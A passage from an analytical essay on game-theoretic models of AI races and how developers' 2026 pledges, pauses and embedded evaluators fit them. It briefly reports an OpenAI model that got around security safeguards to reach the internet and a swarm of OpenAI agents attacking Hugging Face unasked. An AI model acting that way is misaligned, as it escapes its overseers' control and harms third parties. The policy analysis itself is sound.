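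They argue that protecting a project would be very hard. An underground data centre, for example, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still get in. But they argue for deterrence without writing down a formal game. A small game, built here on the same prisoner's dilemma, shows what the argument requires.

Suppose state A races alone and B tries to sabotage it, with a 50% chance of success. Successful sabotage puts the two back on equal terms, worth 0.75 to each. If A loses nothing else, it expects 0.775 from racing, the average of 0.80 if the sabotage fails and 0.75 if it succeeds. Restraint gives A only 0.75, so the threat does not deter it unless A also loses at least 0.05 when its bid fails, for instance through wasted investment. Sabotage that only restores the earlier balance therefore gives A little reason not to race, unlike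 nuclear retaliation, which deters by destroying the attacker.

B must also want to carry out the threat. B gets 0.40 without sabotage and an average of 0.575 with it, so the threat is credible only if B expects to lose less than 0.175 from the attack and A's response. If losing the race is worth nothing to either state, sabotage is worth up to 0.25 to B, which makes the threat more credible. But A also has more to gain by winning, so only a loss of at least 0.30 from a failed bid would deter it.

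Tan argues that the loser of the race cannot strike back. If so, sabotage has to come before the race is over, and the threat of sabotage works only if a rival discovers the project early enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study and could remove the incentive to race while it lasts, but they doubt that it can halt progress permanently. They also warn that it could lead to military escalation, particularly if better security makes covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and a state might hesitate to use them or might start a war by doing so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly suggests that the threat of sabotage alone may lead states to police themselves, but that the same arrangement could also involve actual sabotage and escalation.

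*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state, A, that is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a rival, B, that must choose whether to start a preventive conflict without knowing whether A would respect its sovereignty. If B values keeping its sovereignty at 1, losing it at 0 and fighting now at 0.4, it attacks when it puts the chance of A's restraint below 40%. A therefore wants to signal restraint before it gains the advantage. A promise alone is weak evidence, because an aggressive state has the same reason to make it, so the signal must be one that an aggressive state would be unwilling to send. B's threat of force can give A a reason to reassure it, but if A fails to do so, the result is conflict.

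### Information and enforcement compared

| Device | What it changes | What someone must know | What someone must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Lowers the payoff from racing | Whether a developer raced | Collect the fine, even from the winner |
| Sanction on speed | Removes the unsafe developer's lead | Who is unsafe, early in the race, and whether the risk justifies a sanction | Slow a developer down |
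| Pledge | Makes each developer's safety depend on the other's | Who pledged and who broke the pledge | Punish those who pledged |
| Windfall clause | Raises the payoff from losing | The winner's profits | Make the winner pay |
| Fee on cooperation | Makes risky deals less profitable | How much a deal speeds up development, and the cost of a disaster | Exclude developers from later deals |
| Sabotage | Lowers the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds | How far a secret project has advanced | Attack it without starting a wider war |

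The windfall clause is the only one of these devices that doesn't require anyone to observe how developers behave during the race, which is an advantage when safety is hard to measure. But it depends entirely on enforcement after the race, when the winner may be at its most powerful. A fine has the same weakness if nobody collects it until the race is over.

Developers could reduce this problem by paying in advance. In the example with a 50% chance of detection, each could deposit 0.10 with a third party before the race and lose it if an audit found that it had raced. The third party would already hold the money, whoever won. A deposit cannot replace a large windfall pledge, because the profits do not exist until someone has won.

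## What the proofs assume, and how AI development in 2026 compares

The main models of AI races disagree largely because they make different assumptions. In the table, the loser's payoff is what a developer gets if it loses or falls behind and no disaster happens.

| Model | Players | Who suffers the disaster | What the loser gets | Is the risk known and agreed? | What safety costs | What a developer sees of its rivals | Can it undo its move? |
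|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, single choice | 2 | Both | Second-place payoff *B* | Yes | Speed | Nothing before it chooses | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | 2 | Both | 1 − *W* | Yes | Speed | Nothing before it chooses | No |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | All | 1 − *e* | Yes | Speed | At most, their capabilities | No |
| Polborn, first model | Any number | All | 0 | Yes | Power of the technology | Nothing before it chooses | No |
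| Han and colleagues, main model | 2 | Only the unsafe developer | Income from each round | Not needed, since developers copy success | Money and speed | Past moves, one round later | Yes, every round |
| Tan | 2 | Both | A share *S* | Yes, though each may think its own system safer | Waiting time | Not in the equations | No, deployment is final |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | 2 | Both | A lower profit | Yes | No safety research | A stop, at once or after a random delay | No, stopping is final |
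| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | 2 | Both | A lower profit | Yes | Nothing | Capabilities, at once or after a fixed lag | Yes, at any moment |

Changing a single assumption can reverse a model's conclusion. Restraint can be the dominant strategy when a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. But if a disaster harms everyone and one racing developer is enough to create the full risk, restraint may no longer be the best response to a rival that races. A developer accepts less risk to win if it would keep more of what it values after losing the race without a disaster. Restraint can also fail when only one developer doubts the danger, as in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues.

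The cost of safety determines whether progress in safety research helps. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances by itself, and faster safety progress favours pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh also show that if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In Stafford and colleagues' model, developers can respond to safer technology by deploying it more readily, so better safety can raise the total risk.

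In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once, the race is safest when teams lack information about capabilities. When firms can respond to each other, however, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Tan's model assumes that deployment cannot be reversed, which encourages firms to rush, while *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping cannot be reversed, which makes it safer for a rival to stop too.

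Adding rivals makes safety harder to sustain in Han and colleagues' model but reduces the risk in Polborn's first model. The upper limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms if each firm immediately sees when another stops. Fudenberg and Koh argue that a firm that stops knows the others will see it stop. The same is true for each remaining firm until only one is left, and that firm prefers to stop.

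### What developers say they would do

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said this would be "better for the world".

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026), which is a weaker request than asking for a slowdown. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi.

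The requests became more direct in September. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's appeal for outside help. Days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

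President Trump rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

The companies' statements fit both an assurance game, in which each developer wants to slow down if the others do, and a prisoner's dilemma. Developers would say much the same in either game, because a developer that intends to race does better if its rival holds back. Economists call such statements *cheap talk* because they are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs.

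If a company would keep racing even if it knew that all its rivals had stopped, that suggests a prisoner's dilemma, while if it would stop too, that suggests an assurance game. Asking companies what they would do is an unreliable way to tell the two games apart, because a company that would keep racing has an obvious reason to say it would stop.

Refusals can also be cheap talk. In chicken, each side wants the other to believe that it will race, because the other's best response is then to yield. But if Trump's remark reflects his real view, he values losing at close to zero. An agreement that makes the race safer but still leaves one winner is then hard to sustain without penalties.

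Amodei's own preference is also unclear. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first argument would no longer apply if everyone paused. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei clearly supports slower development by everyone, but he may not prefer a world in which nobody builds the most advanced systems. Katzke and Futerman's argument about superintelligence showed that these two kinds of restraint have different payoffs.

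### Slowing down before rivals do

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, because they give something up when they slow down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

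Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. It had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. In either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would favour a longer wait for everyone than for itself alone, because it benefits when its rivals have to slow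 down too.

There is little evidence about whether rivals responded. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan website. If so, Google kept releasing models after OpenAI's September pause. But it may have trained those models before the pause, so the releases are weak evidence of whether it slowed its training. They also came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they were not a response to it.

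These slowdowns count against the idea that racing is always dominant for OpenAI and Anthropic. They are weaker evidence that either company restrained itself to prevent a disaster that would harm everyone. A company whose model escapes its controls risks its reputation and may face legal action, so it can have good reason to pause whatever its rivals do. Anthropic said it would use its delay partly to protect the new model's weights from theft, which benefits the public but also preserves Anthropic's lead.

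The delay was also too short to test the harder case in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a leader gives up its whole lead before it learns whether its rival will slow down too. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week halt if its rival kept going at the same speed.

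Restraint may bring commercial benefits that most race models leave out. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join, and writes that after a few do so, those companies become much more interested in adopting that practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the media, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

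If this effect is large, a company gains less by cutting safety when others don't, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and thezvi worries that some applicants may praise a practice because they want a job at Anthropic. Amodei also says that the leading company has the most influence over the others. Anthropic therefore has a reason to stay ahead even if it aims to make everyone safer. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

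### What rivals can see

Pacing depends on each developer noticing soon enough when another speeds up. Most of the restraint that OpenAI and Anthropic have described applies to internal work. A rival cannot easily tell when Anthropic starts pretraining, or whether a new model begins helping researchers after 14 days or after two days.

A pause in public releases could give a company more time to build a secret lead. In the hidden-progress version of the game in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, rivals learn about a new model only when a firm deploys it, so they would not see improvements that a company kept making internally during the pause. Delaying pretraining works against this, but only if rivals believe the delay is real.

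Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI argues a laboratory that slows down on its own cannot know, without shared standards, whether the others are doing the same. OpenAI also said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Outsiders may not need to see everything immediately, since pacing can survive some delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model if racing is dangerous enough.

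Embedded evaluators are the main attempt so far to let outsiders see what happens inside AI companies. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing, and compares them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

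CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

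Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers. Earlier in October, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. thezvi welcomes the access but thinks it falls short of the original promise, because companies still have intellectual property to hide.

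Anthropic says that information about its computing power and training is too commercially sensitive to publish, yet this is some of the information a rival would most want when judging how fast Anthropic is moving. An evaluator such as METR could check Anthropic's pacing without revealing that information, by confirming that Anthropic had started pretraining no earlier than January or had kept to the waiting period. The report would have to come quickly, and rivals would have to trust METR. Anthropic would need similar reports about its rivals before it could make its own restraint depend on theirs.

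OpenAI has proposed a common measure of capability that would combine *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, with other tests. A reliable measure could let developers see how far their rivals had advanced, much as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's main model. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

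### How many rivals, and how far apart

Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can be an equilibrium for two firms. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, a two-firm model might be a reasonable simplification. Google's recent releases cast some doubt on this. Google claims the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. The claimed ranking covers only coding, but it suggests that an agreement between only Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out a serious rival.

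The small gap between American companies has opposite effects in two of the models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a close rival forces the leader to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader with a small advantage gives up less by letting its rival catch up, so a gap of a few months would help, provided the follower then slows down.

If American companies slowed down but Chinese developers did not, the American lead would limit how much time the slowdown could gain. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese developers progressed at the speed American companies would have kept without a slowdown, they would catch up once the American companies had delayed their own progress by the length of the lead, however they slowed down. With a one-year lead, a halt would let Chinese developers catch up in one year.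 At half speed, the lead would last two years, but the American companies would make a year's worth of normal progress in that time, so they would still gain only one year.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety work "an extra year or two". By his own estimate of the lead, American companies could gain at most one of those years before losing their advantage. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to prevent the theft and unauthorised copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could extend the lead by slowing the follower, but they might also make cooperation with China harder.

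The estimate would be too pessimistic if Chinese developers depended heavily on copying American ones, because they would slow down near the frontier as they ran out of things to copy. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, particularly if the worry is that China would go on to push the frontier much further on its own.

### Disagreement about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, firms that are level with each other prefer to race if the hazard is a constant 4% a year and to pace if it is 12%. Two developers whose estimates of the hazard differed by a factor of three could therefore disagree about whether to race.

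Public warnings are hard to turn into estimates of that kind. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In his November essay, he says that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Neither statement includes a yearly probability of disaster, and the damage he describes is far less than the permanent end of all profits.

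Companies that support limits on AI want to limit different things. Amodei's waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from rapidly building better ones without human involvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that even a system with human values could escape control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. Two developers could therefore each think they were showing restraint while seeing the other as racing.

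Critics disagree even more about how much restraint the danger calls for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. He finds a 14-day wait almost absurdly small. If six more generations of models remained before the dangerous stage, as he assumes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks, or to about 12 to 18 months under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress. The actual slowdown would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

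Some critics fear giving officials the power to stop AI more than they fear the danger that power is meant to prevent. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. A developer that shares this view may see joining an agreement as dangerous in itself, which would make its payoff from mutual restraint lower than the models assume.

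Amodei also rejects a premise of many race models, that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He writes that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and control their systems. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a careful firm and a careless one create the same hazard if they have the same capability.

If care matters a great deal, developers can reduce the danger by taking more care as well as by limiting capability. But a developer that considers itself unusually careful also has a reason to go first, and Tan calls this reason the saviour premium. Amodei says that his Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Yet he applies similar reasoning to states when he argues that authoritarian governments must not develop powerful AI first.

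Accidents might bring developers' estimates closer together. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei calls for a slowdown because of this attack and because AI has begun to speed up AI research. He thinks every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to them.

Tan predicted that a serious but survivable accident would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. Anthropic's later delay came without a new law, which is some evidence against that prediction. The evidence is weak because the delay was short and Amodei's second reason alone might have caused it.

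### Who could enforce an agreement

If the race is an assurance game and trust is high, developers may keep an agreement without penalties. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, keeping the agreement requires some punishment that makes racing less attractive. The agreements of 2026 rely mostly on trust.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The voluntary accord may help companies form similar expectations, but a signatory that broke its pledge would face no legal penalty.

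OpenAI's plan for shared limits has the same gap. Diario TI notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen if one did not. Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed private bodies test models and block their training or deployment. Such a law would come much closer to changing the game, because an American company could no longer gain a lead by refusing to take part.

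A law could also reduce competition for reasons unrelated to safety. Le Pogam argues that expensive rules would favour established laboratories that can afford large legal teams. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings that intervention might mainly protect existing firms and their profits. This protection could make those firms more willing to accept a slowdown, so their support for regulation does not prove they expect it to reduce the danger.

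Companies that try to coordinate on their own face a different legal problem. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. He also thinks legislation may take too long, so he wants companies to develop voluntary standards in the meantime. Trump's opposition makes early support from the White House unlikely. However, Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions.

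An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI. If the countries later agreed on limits, the channel could help one side explain an accident before the other mistook it for a violation and retaliated.
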